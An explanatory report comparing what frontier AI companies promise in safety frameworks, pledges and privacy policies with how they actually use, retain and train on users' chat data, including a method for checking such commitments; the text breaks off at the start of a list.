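# How AI companies' safety and privacy commitments compare with their handling of user data and their model releases

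## What AI companies publish, and what happens to a conversation

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and are known in the field as frontier labs. They sell access to their models to other businesses and offer them to the public as chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Outsiders can rarely see how a lab tests a model before release or what it does with what users type, so most public knowledge of both comes from the labs' own documents. Some of these documents contain commitments, which are statements of what a company will or will not do that are specific enough to check against its conduct.

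Many people rely on those statements. OpenAI says ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). The number of people is probably lower. In a 2025 study, OpenAI's researchers counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so someone with two accounts or two devices could count twice (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026). Only about one in twelve weekly users pays, so most have the data terms of a free account. In the United States, about half of adults have used an AI tool, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center study cited by ABC News in *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026).

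### The documents

AI companies publish some texts about the dangers of their models and others about users' data. These texts differ in who writes them, who they are written for and what happens if the company ignores them.

| Document | What it contains | Who writes it, and for whom | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The severe risks a company tests for, and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of danger | Safety and policy staff, for governments, researchers and the press | Until recently nobody; now California's attorney general, for the largest developers |
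| Voluntary pledge to a government | Promises that several companies make together, such as testing models before release | Officials and executives, for the public | Nobody directly |
| System card (some companies say model card) | The safety tests for one model and their results | Research and safety staff, for researchers and customers | Mostly nobody, though California requires some disclosures at release |
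| Terms of service | The contract between company and user | Lawyers, for users | Either party, in court or arbitration |
| Privacy policy | Which personal data the company collects, why, and who receives it | Lawyers, for users and regulators | Privacy and consumer-protection authorities |
| Help page | Settings and practices in everyday language | Product and support staff, for users | Consumer-protection authorities, if it misleads |
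| Executive statement | A blog post, interview or testimony | Executives, for the press, investors and lawmakers | Rarely anyone, unless it misleads customers or investors |

The voluntary pledges have the least legal force of these. Seven companies made pledges at the White House in July 2023, and sixteen promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Neither agreement carries a penalty, so a company that falls short faces bad press and perhaps displeasure from officials. Safety frameworks used to carry no penalty either, but in 2025 California adopted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and lets the state's attorney general seek fines. Each company still writes its own framework and can change it, so the law mostly holds companies to standards they set themselves.

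Privacy policies have had law behind them for longer, but they tend to be vague. OpenAI's *Privacy policy* lists "to improve and develop our Services" among its purposes for using personal data, which a reader could easily take to mean fixing bugs. A separate page, *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), explains that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Anyone checking a data promise therefore has to read the help pages too. Stanford researchers who compared six companies ended up with 28 documents, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025). Help pages also change quickly and leave little trace. OpenAI marks its main page on consumer data with a label like "Updated: 6 hours ago", which doesn't show what changed or what the page looked like a month earlier.

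### The laws behind the privacy texts

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, collect no more than it needs and keep to the purposes it stated. People can ask to see their data, object to its use or request its deletion, and each country's data protection authority can investigate and fine companies. Companies mostly rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis for training. This basis needs no consent, but the company must weigh its interest against people's rights. EU regulators accept that it can be valid, as King and Saade explain in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (2026), a Stanford policy brief.

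The United States has no general federal privacy law. The closest equivalent is the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018, which requires companies to describe their data practices comprehensively and gives California residents rights over their data, including the right to have it deleted.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also enforces an older federal rule against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company breaks the deception part of the rule when it tells customers something likely to mislead a reasonable person about a matter that affects their choices, whether in a contract, a help page or an advertisement. According to King and Saade, the FTC has made companies that misled customers about their data delete both the data and the models built from it.

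The deception rule works best against specific promises, so the FTC has little basis for applying it to a company that makes few of them.

### One message, from typing to storage

Suppose someone with a personal account types, "I've had a rash on my hands since I started at the bakery on Mill Street. Is it the flour?"

The app sends the message and the earlier part of the conversation to the company's servers, and the model produces a reply. The company then saves the message and the reply under the user's account, so the conversation can reappear in the chat history. OpenAI stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. Companies also collect more than the text. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists device identifiers, crash reports, the user's general location and information from any other apps the user has connected.

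Next, or at the same time, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) scores the conversation for signs of forbidden use, such as planning an attack. The question about a rash would presumably pass. Anthropic explains in *How long do you store my data?* that when a classifier flags a chat, the company may keep the text well past the normal deletion date, and the score for even longer.

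A person may also read the conversation. OpenAI says it allows this for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models. Users can opt out of the last of these. At Google, reviewers see a subset of chats, judge whether the chatbot's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones. Turning off the Keep Activity setting stops future chats from going to reviewers for product improvement, but human review for safety continues. Many products have a temporary or incognito mode that keeps a chat out of the history and out of ordinary training, though the company still holds a copy for a while.

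### Opt-in and opt-out

Whether a conversation can be used for training depends on a setting and its default. An opt-in setting allows this only if the user agrees, while an opt-out setting allows it unless the user refuses. Many people never open the settings menu, so for most of them the default determines whether their conversations can be used.

OpenAI trains its models on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and this default is the same on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to its article *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*. All six US developers in the Stanford comparison trained on chats by default, and King and Saade want lawmakers to require opt-in instead. Google uses both opt-out and opt-in within a single product. While Keep Activity is on, it trains its models on text chats, but it uses voice recordings and live video for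 improvement only if the user agrees to that separately.

An opt-out usually covers less than its label suggests. At OpenAI it applies to new conversations, so older ones may already have been used for training. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists cases in which the company may use a chat to improve models even if the user hasn't turned on the general training setting. These include feedback and chats flagged for safety review, which can help train the models that detect abuse. Submitting feedback, such as a thumbs-down, can share more than the answer being rated. When a Google user with Keep Activity off submits feedback, Google also receives up to the last 24 hours of their chats and may use them to develop its AI.

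### How a conversation gets into a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus code that uses them to predict text. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer has the model guess the next word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "Instead of turning left, she turned". The guesses are close to random at first. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right words more likely, and it repeats this until the model predicts well.

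A pre-trained model can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. A second stage, post-training, teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Users' conversations are especially useful at this stage because they show what people really ask, including badly worded questions. Companies do not publish their full methods, but the common ones are well known. A reviewer can write a better answer to a user's question, and the developer then trains the model to produce answers like it. A person or another model can compare two candidate answers, and training then makes the preferred kind more likely. The developer can also use the question alone, letting the model attempt it many times and reinforcing the attempts that score well. In each case, much as in pre-training, the procedure works out which small changes to the weights would improve the result and makes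 them.

When a user deletes a conversation, it disappears from the chat history at once and from the company's main storage some weeks later, with exceptions for legal and security needs. If the company has not yet used the conversation for training, deleting it normally keeps it out of future models. If the company has already trained on it, deleting it does not change the model. The conversation made tiny changes across billions of weights, and later training changed those weights again. Nobody keeps a record of how much each conversation contributed to each weight, so there is no separate piece to remove. Anthropic tells users that a deleted chat will not be used to train future models, but that it stays in models already trained and in training runs already under way.

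Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the model from scratch, but the methods have serious limits so far. According to King and Saade, the only certain way to remove specific data is to retrain the model without it, which is immensely expensive.

Users probably don't need to worry very much about most conversations, since training on one question about flour makes almost no difference to how a model behaves. The worry is memorization, where a model reproduces a passage from its training data word for word. OpenAI writes that its models do not store copies of the data they learn from, and Anthropic writes that models do not store text like a database. These are fair descriptions of how the software works, but they do not rule out memorization, because a model can hold the information needed to rebuild a passage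 without storing the passage in a file. OpenAI itself removes duplicate text to reduce the risk of a model repeating its training data.

King and Saade report that models are more likely to memorize uncommon data and data they see late in training. Personal conversations are full of uncommon details, and post-training comes late, so chats used in post-training seem more likely to be memorized. This is still an inference. As of King's 2025 testimony to Congress, *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, memorization had been demonstrated with text taken from the internet but not with chats.

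### De-identification

Companies often respond to privacy concerns by citing de-identification, the removal of names and other details so that data no longer identifies a person. In practice, the term covers measures that vary widely in strength.

The simplest method is to cut the link between a chat and the user's account. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID, such as an email address, before using them for training, and Google disconnects chats from accounts before outside reviewers receive them. The text stays the same, so the rash message would still mention a new employee at a bakery on Mill Street, and a colleague could work out who wrote it. A more thorough method also filters the text. Anthropic says it will use tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, and OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, but outsiders can't tell from either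 statement how much gets through. Filters find phone numbers easily but have a harder time with harmless details that together fit only one person.

De-identification is meant to protect privacy, but it can also prevent users from having a copy of their conversation deleted. OpenAI deletes cleared chats from its systems unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. This makes practical sense, since a company that has really cut the link may no longer be able to tell which user a chat came from.

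### Consumer and business services

Different rules apply if the bakery pays for the account. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or on what software developers send through its API (the programming interface that lets other software use a model), though those customers can opt in. Anthropic does not train on its commercial customers' chats unless they join a partner program, send feedback or otherwise opt in. Google keeps separate privacy pages for business, school and public-sector customers. If an employee asked the same model the same question from a personal account and from the bakery's account, only the question from the personal account would go into training by default.

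The GDPR, the European data protection law, distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. For business accounts, the employer is normally the controller and the AI company is the processor. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* therefore does not apply to people whose employer provides their account, or to people using another company's app that runs on Claude. They have to look up the employer's or app company's policy, and people using such an app may not know that it uses Claude.

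A company that promises not to train on business data may still keep a copy of it. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has stored all prompts that customers send to its most capable class of models, and all the models' outputs, for 30 days for safety work. This applies on every platform that offers those models. It changed nothing for personal accounts, because Anthropic was already storing their chats.

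## Working out what a company has promised

Checking a company's promises starts with finding statements that evidence could contradict. One example is "We delete chats within 30 days of your request", which would be false if a chat still existed on day 60. "We take your privacy seriously" is too vague to check this way, because a company could train on every conversation it receives and still make that claim.

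Published commitments rarely state exactly what a company must do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight pledges that AI companies made to the US government in 2023. The pledges mixed specific actions with reasons for them, and did not specify how much a company had to do. The researchers turned the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording, and developed more specific criteria as scorers disagreed. They answered "yes" only if the company itself had published evidence of the action. A "no" could therefore mean that the company had done nothing, or that it had acted but not published evidence.

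### Recording a claim

Anyone checking a claim needs to know who made it and when, its exact wording, which product and region it covers, what exceptions it has, and whether the company kept the right to change it.

Who made a statement matters because a user can enforce a company's terms of service much more easily than an executive's answer in an interview. Governments also write many of the texts that companies later endorse, and a company has promised only the parts it agreed to.

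Small differences in wording can decide whether a company has kept a promise. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of updating the public copy of its constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In the change log of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) reports that in July it changed the deadline to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text. The company called this a clarification. But suppose staff had rewritten the constitution in March and the company had not deployed a model trained on the new version by August. Anthropic would arguably have missed its goal under the February wording but met it under the July wording.

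The log also shows why a checker should save dated copies. The roadmap gave the deadline for a security project as September 15 instead of September 30 until Anthropic corrected the typo on July 29. Anyone who had copied the page before then and returned on September 20 could have wrongly reported a missed deadline. Some companies make this easier. Anthropic (2026) lists every version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023 and links marked-up comparisons for several, though not for version 3.0, a complete rewrite. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page gives dates for four versions of Google's framework.

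People can easily accuse a company wrongly if they overlook which products and regions a promise covers. For example, OpenAI's promise about business workspaces doesn't cover Plus accounts, so training on chats from a Plus account doesn't break it. If a company offers a right to object under European law, a user in Texas may not have that right. A record of a promise should also include its exceptions, even when the company puts them on a different page.

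Nearly every company reserves the right to change its documents. A promise holds until the company changes it, and some companies limit how they may do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect. Publishing a version a week after it took effect would break that promise, even if nobody objected to the contents.

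The table below applies the method to a real promise about user data, from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has completed or substantially changed.

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Anthropic, on its public list of safety goals |
| Wording | Finish an internal report on data retention, then within six weeks "publish a new goal related to this or announce" that there won't be one |
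| Date | Set on February 19, 2026, with the report due by April 1 |
| Product | None named; the goal concerns retention terms for customers in general |
| Region | None named |
| Exceptions | None, but the report is internal |
| Right to change | Yes, the list is "subject to change" |
| What would contradict it | No new goal or announcement within six weeks of the report |

Anthropic finished the report on March 29 and announced on May 5 that it would not set a new goal, so it kept the promise a few days before the deadline. The promise was easy to check, though outsiders have to take the company's word that the report exists. It didn't protect anyone, because Anthropic could have kept it whatever the report concluded.

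### Wording that weakens a claim

A company that writes "we may use your conversations to train our models" gives itself permission without telling users whether it does so, and no evidence could contradict the statement. "May" is more misleading in a sentence that sounds protective, such as "we may remove personal details before training", which would be true even if the company never removed any. A checker should treat "may use" as a warning that the practice is possible, and should not record "may remove" as a promise.

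The phrase "improve our services" covers too much. If the company explains elsewhere that it includes training, as OpenAI does, the checker should record that explanation alongside the phrase. If the company doesn't, the phrase neither confirms nor rules out training, and a user who read it more narrowly can't show that the company broke a promise.

Companies use "de-identified" for both weak and strong measures, so it is useful to record what the company removes and from where. California's privacy law defines the term more strictly. It requires that nobody could reasonably link the information to a particular person, and that the business publicly commit not to try. If a company uses the term in that legal sense, a single chat that plainly identified its author would be evidence against the company's claim.

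Safety frameworks use similar phrases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies used terms like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. The researchers accept that such discretion may be sensible when the technology is so uncertain, but it makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

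A promise to do one thing or another can also let a company choose the weaker option. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports assessing its models' dangers. When a report describes a safeguard, the company's policy requires it either to keep to that description or to track and report noteworthy changes. Anthropic could therefore drop the safeguard and still meet this requirement by reporting the change. The policy adds that the company should make "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from raising the risk significantly, but only Anthropic can say how strong the attempt was.

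### The four results

Sometimes a check finds that the company did what it said. Otherwise there are four possible results, illustrated here with an invented chatbot company, Fernway.

A company breaks a commitment when it does something that contradicts a promise in force at the time. Fernway states on its help page throughout the spring that it doesn't train on chats from paid accounts. Documents from a lawsuit later show that it trained its April model on those chats.

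A company revises a commitment when it changes the promise before or at the same time as the practice. For example, Fernway emails its paying customers in June to say that from July 1 it will train on their new chats unless they opt out, and it starts on July 1. Fernway did not break a promise that was in force, though customers may feel cheated and may have good reasons to leave.

An uncovered practice is conduct that no published promise addresses, even if the company's general statements suggest protection. For example, Fernway hires contractors to read chats and rate the answers. It tells users on its website that "your trust is everything to us" but not who reads their conversations. The practice may still be illegal, since privacy law applies whether or not a company makes promises.

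A commitment is unverifiable if outsiders can't tell from the available evidence whether the company has kept it. Fernway promises to erase deleted chats from its backup copies within 90 days. A user can see that a chat has gone from the history, but nobody outside the company can look at the backups. Commitments often stay unverifiable only until better evidence arrives. A regulator's inspection, a leak or a court order could show whether Fernway had kept its promise.

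The hardest distinction to draw is between broken and revised commitments. Suppose Fernway has told users for two years, "We will not train on your conversations." It then gives a month's notice of a new policy and, after that month, trains on its whole archive, including chats from those two years. Fernway would argue that it changed the promise before it changed its practice. A user could reply that they typed those messages because of the old promise and can't undo that now.

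The verdict depends largely on how the old promise was worded. "We will not train on your conversations" sounds like a promise about those particular conversations for as long as Fernway holds them. If Fernway used that wording, the checker should conclude that it revised its commitment for new chats and broke it for old ones. "We do not currently train on conversations" describes a practice and suggests that it might change. With that wording, it is less clear whether Fernway broke its commitment for old chats, and the checker should publish both versions of the text so that readers can judge.

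### User data in the safety frameworks

The safety frameworks of twelve AI companies contain very little about user data, though someone worried about their conversations might reasonably start with a document that has "safety" in its title. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these frameworks and comes from METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea of them in 2023.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A leak of private conversations could ruin many lives without coming near that threshold. The framework mentions "data privacy controls" once, in a passage on how threat models should guide the company's security work, and it doesn't limit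 training on chats or how long OpenAI keeps them. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was coming. OpenAI was still using the framework to classify its newest model in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1.

OpenAI has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California's law and the European Union's rules. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as the foundation of its approach and the new one as an application of it to specific legal duties. The new framework sets a lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also addresses user data directly, stating that the company runs a security and privacy program to protect model weights, training data and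 customer data from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise". This is a promise to guard data against intruders and careless staff, but it doesn't restrict OpenAI's own use of that data, because access is authorized when the company decides to train on a chat.

Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, which the company defines as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. The policy lists personal privacy among the reasons for redacting parts of a published Risk Report, but it sets no limit on training or retention. Anthropic's roadmap addressed retention for a few months, in its goal about an internal report, but the company describes roadmap goals as "not hard commitments".

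Google describes its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which addresses severe risks from the most capable models, as an addition to its other responsibility practices. Meta's framework, first published in 2025, concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, while xAI's 2025 framework dealt with malicious use and loss of control over AI. A company has little reason to discuss chat logs when writing about these subjects, but a document's text is better evidence of what it promises than its subject is. Before recording that any of the three companies promised nothing about user data, a checker should search the current version of its framework for "user data", "retention" and "privacy", and should repeat the search for each new version.

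### User data in the voluntary pledges and the EU code

The seventh of the 2023 White House commitments mentions privacy. Its title is about prioritizing research on societal risks, including "protecting privacy", and in its text the companies "commit generally" to a list of goals that includes "advancing privacy". Wang and colleagues turned those two words into the question of whether the company takes steps to advance privacy. The text hardly supports a more specific question. A company could earn a yes by publishing a paper on privacy-preserving techniques, even if it trained on every consumer chat it holds.

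The commitments also had a narrow scope. For the first seven companies, which agreed to them in July 2023, they covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. For the companies that joined that September, they covered only models more powerful than the company's own best model. The signatories meant to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, which leaves room for dispute about when the commitments end. The pledge of "advancing privacy" lacks a specific goal and a description of the evidence that would show a company had met it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges include both.

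In Seoul in May 2024, companies committed to assess severe risks from their frontier models, set thresholds for those risks, explain what they will do if a model crosses one, and publish a framework. They also committed to secure unreleased model weights, but the Seoul commitments don't cover users' conversations.

The G7 countries' code of conduct, which came out of their Hiroshima process in October 2023, comes closer. One of its eleven points is that developers should disclose privacy policies where appropriate, including policies on personal data, user prompts and the outputs of AI systems. Another is that they should protect personal data appropriately, and the suggested measures include testing that models do not reveal confidential information. But a group of governments issued the code, so it becomes a company's commitment only if the company says it will follow it. Even then, a company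 could comply by publishing a privacy policy that permits nearly everything.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code's transparency chapter includes a form for recording where a company's training data came from, with user data as one of the options, but the code doesn't require the company to publish the form. The AI Act separately requires developers to publish a summary of the content they trained on, which is more useful to outsiders. The European Commission's template for the summary includes a yes-or-no question about whether that content included users' interactions with the model. Anyone can compare the answer with the company's privacy policy, though the requirement doesn't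 stop a company from training on chats.

### Does a promise of safety include privacy?

Some people argue that by presenting itself as safety-focused, a company promises to be careful with users' conversations. The argument has some merit, because most users will never read a safety framework, so its definition of catastrophic risk can't shape what they expect. In everyday speech, a safe product doesn't hurt the person using it, and exposing someone's medical questions would hurt them.

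Experts and companies have also used the word "safety" broadly. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, covered privacy along with bias and copyright. The White House commitments listed "advancing privacy" right after "advancing AI safety research". OpenAI included its privacy program in a document about catastrophic risk. The American rule against deception depends on what a reasonable customer would believe, so general talk of safety could count against a company if it appeared next to something more specific and misleading.

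The companies can answer that they defined their terms. Anthropic says its policy is only one part of its approach to safety and points readers to other documents for other concerns. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high bar so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms. Among experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise limited the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left privacy to other assessments.

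A more serious difficulty is that nobody can say what the implied promise would be. One user might infer that the company never trains on chats, another that it trains only with permission, and a third that it deletes everything after a month. Someone checking the company's conduct can't compare it with all three, and choosing one would mean deciding on the company's behalf what it had promised.

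Work on safety can also give a company reasons to keep more data. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists possible safeguards against dangerous misuse, including automated monitoring of requests and replies, human review, identity checks and channels to law enforcement. Anthropic plans to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks by looking for patterns across many users' interactions, with little or no human involvement. When Anthropic set its data retention goal, it wrote that offering "zero data retention" to every customer "would greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse. It dropped the goal in May and announced a project to change retention for certain future models. The 30-day storage rule for its most capable models followed in June.

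A company can do this monitoring without holding the data itself. According to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, a newer Anthropic system lets business customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own retention rules, as long as Anthropic's systems can still check it for misuse. OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement a month earlier.

The case against counting an implied promise as a commitment is stronger. If a company known for its safety work trains on chats, and none of its documents rule that out, no commitment covers the practice. Critics can fairly say that the company's image led users to expect better, but to show a broken commitment they would need a sentence about data, most likely from the privacy policy or the help pages.

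## Reading privacy policies for what companies do with chats

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford comparison of six US companies, is a useful model of how to read privacy policies and help pages. It covers whether each company trains on chats, what other personal data it uses for training and how users can refuse. Its main finding holds up well, but the paper contradicts itself in several places, and working out why is good practice for reading these documents.

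### How the researchers chose and read the documents

King and colleagues picked Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because all six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety and security. By some estimates, their chatbots had nearly 90% of the US market. The researchers looked only at each company's public chatbot, such as Microsoft's Copilot or Amazon's Nova, and only at documents in force in May 2025.

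The researchers collected the documents in two rounds. They began with each company's main privacy policy and followed its links to other pages that covered the chatbot. Some of these pages were too general, so the researchers also opened a new account with every chatbot and collected whatever the company linked during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings menu. The two rounds produced the 28 documents, including some FAQs. The researchers deliberately left out system cards and other pages that a user would have to go looking for.

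They then coded the documents, labeling each passage by subject, such as retention or sharing with other companies. Most of the labels came from the CCPA, the California privacy law, which requires a company to list the kinds of personal information it collected over the past year, where it got them, why it collected them and who else received them. They took a few more from the GDPR and created others for subjects that existing privacy rules don't capture, such as training data. They coded by hand because they didn't trust language models to do it accurately, and a second team member reviewed each person's work. They don't report how often the coder and the reviewer disagreed, so readers can't tell how many of the answers were hard to decide.

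Finally, the researchers gave each company a "Yes", "No" or "Not Specified" for each practice. Microsoft's statement that it does "not train Copilot on data from" signed-in users under 18 is easy to code as a "No". "Not Specified" is less informative, because they used it both when a company didn't mention a practice and when its wording was ambiguous. Future studies should code these cases separately, since a company that has written something vague has at least given users a warning.

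### Coding a vague sentence

Amazon was the hardest company to code. Neither its main privacy policy nor the policy for its cloud business mentioned AI training or the collection of chats. The researchers relied instead on a notice in Nova's chat window, where Amazon told users that their interactions and any content they submitted "may be reviewed and retained" for several purposes, including improving its AI models.

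This sentence in Amazon's notice mentions interactions, files and images, so it covers uploads as well as typed messages. It includes improving AI models as a purpose but doesn't use the word "train". A company could use chat data to improve a model without training on it, by studying the model's mistakes or testing a new version on old chats. Still, training is the most natural reading, and the sentence doesn't rule it out.

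The next thing to settle is whether Amazon describes a practice or reserves a right. "May" only reserves a right. The notice doesn't mention a setting, so the right seems to apply to users who do nothing, and it gives neither a way to refuse nor a time limit. A careful record would therefore contain several entries:

- Amazon's written policies don't address training on chats.
- In the chat window, Amazon reserves the right to use chats and uploads to improve AI models, by default.
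- Amazon probably trains on chats, but the notice doesn't establish that it does.
- Amazon doesn't specify an opt-out or a retention period.

The record should include a dated screenshot of any notice in the chat window. Companies often archive old versions of a privacy policy, but they can change these notices without leaving a public copy.

### What the six companies wrote

The table combines the main results with two rows from the researchers' separate table of training data. The entry for Anthropic's default reflects a change the company announced in August 2025, after the May cut-off.

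| Practice | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a clear opt-out | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trains on uploaded documents | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Yes | No | Not specified |
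| Trains on data from its other products | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Allows accounts for ages 13 to 18 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The top row matters most. The wording of a setting may affect how many people change the default. OpenAI calls its switch "Improve the model for everyone", and King and colleagues argue that the phrase is designed to make people feel guilty about refusing. A journalist who compared six chatbots in Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot* found the same switch where most people would look, changed it in under a minute and called ChatGPT the most straightforward of the six. Both assessments seem fair, since a switch can be easy to find and still have a label that discourages people from turning it off.

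The companies also differed in what data they used for training besides chats. Microsoft ruled out training on the contents of uploaded files, but it did use images after removing metadata and blurring faces. It also listed Bing, the news site MSN and people's interactions with its ads as sources of training data. Meta used posts, photos and captions from its social networks but not private messages. The researchers struggled to tell whether Google trained Gemini on data from products like Google Docs. They worry that companies are writing policies broad enough to cover almost any product, which is hard to reconcile with the legal principle that a company should use data only for the purpose it gave when collecting it.

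#### Sensitive data

California law treats some information as sensitive, including health, sexual orientation, religion, precise location, and the contents of emails and text messages. Residents can tell a company to limit its use of this data. People tell chatbots a great deal of it and usually explain the circumstances. A form might record that someone has HIV, while a conversation might also reveal how they got it.

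In the 2025 documents, only Microsoft described removing particular kinds of personal data from chats before training, including names, phone numbers, addresses and "sensitive personal data". Anthropic and OpenAI instead described training their models not to disclose personal information. That should make leaks less likely, but the information is still in the training data. Anthropic has since said that it also filters or obscures sensitive data. No company explained in its policies how it would filter a question like the bakery worker's, where removing everything about health would leave very little to train on.

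The newer documents have narrow protections that are easy to mistake for broad ones. In its *US privacy policy*, OpenAI promises not to process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". This limits profiling, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from training on a chat about someone's illness. In January 2026 Anthropic added a separate policy on consumer health data. According to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the new policy applies to people in US states with health-data laws who connect a health app to Claude. The ordinary policy covers someone who types a question about a rash without connecting an app.

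#### Children's data

The companies took four approaches to children. Anthropic didn't accept users under 18, but it didn't check ages at sign-up. Microsoft allowed teenagers but said it didn't train on their chats. Google trained on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI didn't explain how they treated teenagers' chats, and the researchers concluded that all three probably trained on them by default.

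That conclusion is a reasonable inference, but the policies don't state it. If a company has a general rule for personal accounts and mentions no exception for teenagers, the rule presumably applies to them. OpenAI's documents still suggest this. Its US policy requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and parents can link their account to a teenager's and manage some settings. *Data controls in ChatGPT* adds that a parent's settings may limit whether the user can change the training switch, but it doesn't exempt teenagers from the default.

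King and colleagues object to training on children's chats partly because children can't legally consent to it. They recommend that companies never include children by default.

#### Practices that appear only in secondary pages

For nearly every company, the researchers found practices that were described in a help page or product notice but not in the main privacy policy. They needed six documents to understand ChatGPT's practices: OpenAI's main policy, an addendum on data processing and four FAQ pages. Google put the details about Gemini in a separate notice, and Anthropic had one on model training.

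Some of these pages are much clearer than the main policy, and a short explanation next to a setting helps people more than a long legal document they will never open. King and colleagues accept this defense, but they argue that the main policy should contain the same facts, because the CCPA describes a privacy policy as a comprehensive account of a company's practices. They point out that most companies email customers about a substantial change to the main policy but not about a change to a secondary page. A company could therefore change what it tells people about training without most of them hearing about it.

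### Where the study contradicts itself

King and colleagues write in the abstract that all six companies "appear to" train on chats by default, yet in the table they mark Amazon "Not Specified". The table reflects Amazon's written policies, while the abstract also takes into account the notice in Nova's chat window. The words "appear to" matter because the finding is an inference from one sentence for Amazon, whereas the other five companies' documents support it. Stanford HAI left out this qualification in its own summary of the study, stating that all six companies train on chats by default.

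Google's opt-out is a similar case. The table lists Google as having a clear way to opt out, but the researchers write in the text that Google and Meta "do not share clear routes to opt-out", citing Google's general privacy policy. In March 2025, two months before the study's cut-off, Google told users on its Gemini privacy page that turning off a setting called Gemini Apps Activity would stop the company from using future conversations to improve its machine learning. The table is right if secondary pages count, and the text is right only about the main policy. A user could also fairly complain that "Gemini Apps Activity" doesn't sound like a training control.

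The text and table are less consistent about retention. According to the text, every company seems to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks, but the table lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. Most likely, the text includes exceptional cases and the table describes ordinary chats. However, the examples in the text don't show indefinite storage. Google kept human-reviewed chats for three years, and Anthropic kept chats for five years if it could train on them.

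Even a "Yes" in that row can mean different things. OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it and then, with some exceptions, removes it within 30 days. Meta wrote that it keeps information "as long as we need it" for its products, for legal reasons, or to protect its own or others' interests. That wording lets Meta, rather than the user, decide when the storage ends. Recording the period, who can end it and the exceptions would be more useful than a "Yes".

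Some of the contradictions look like plain errors:

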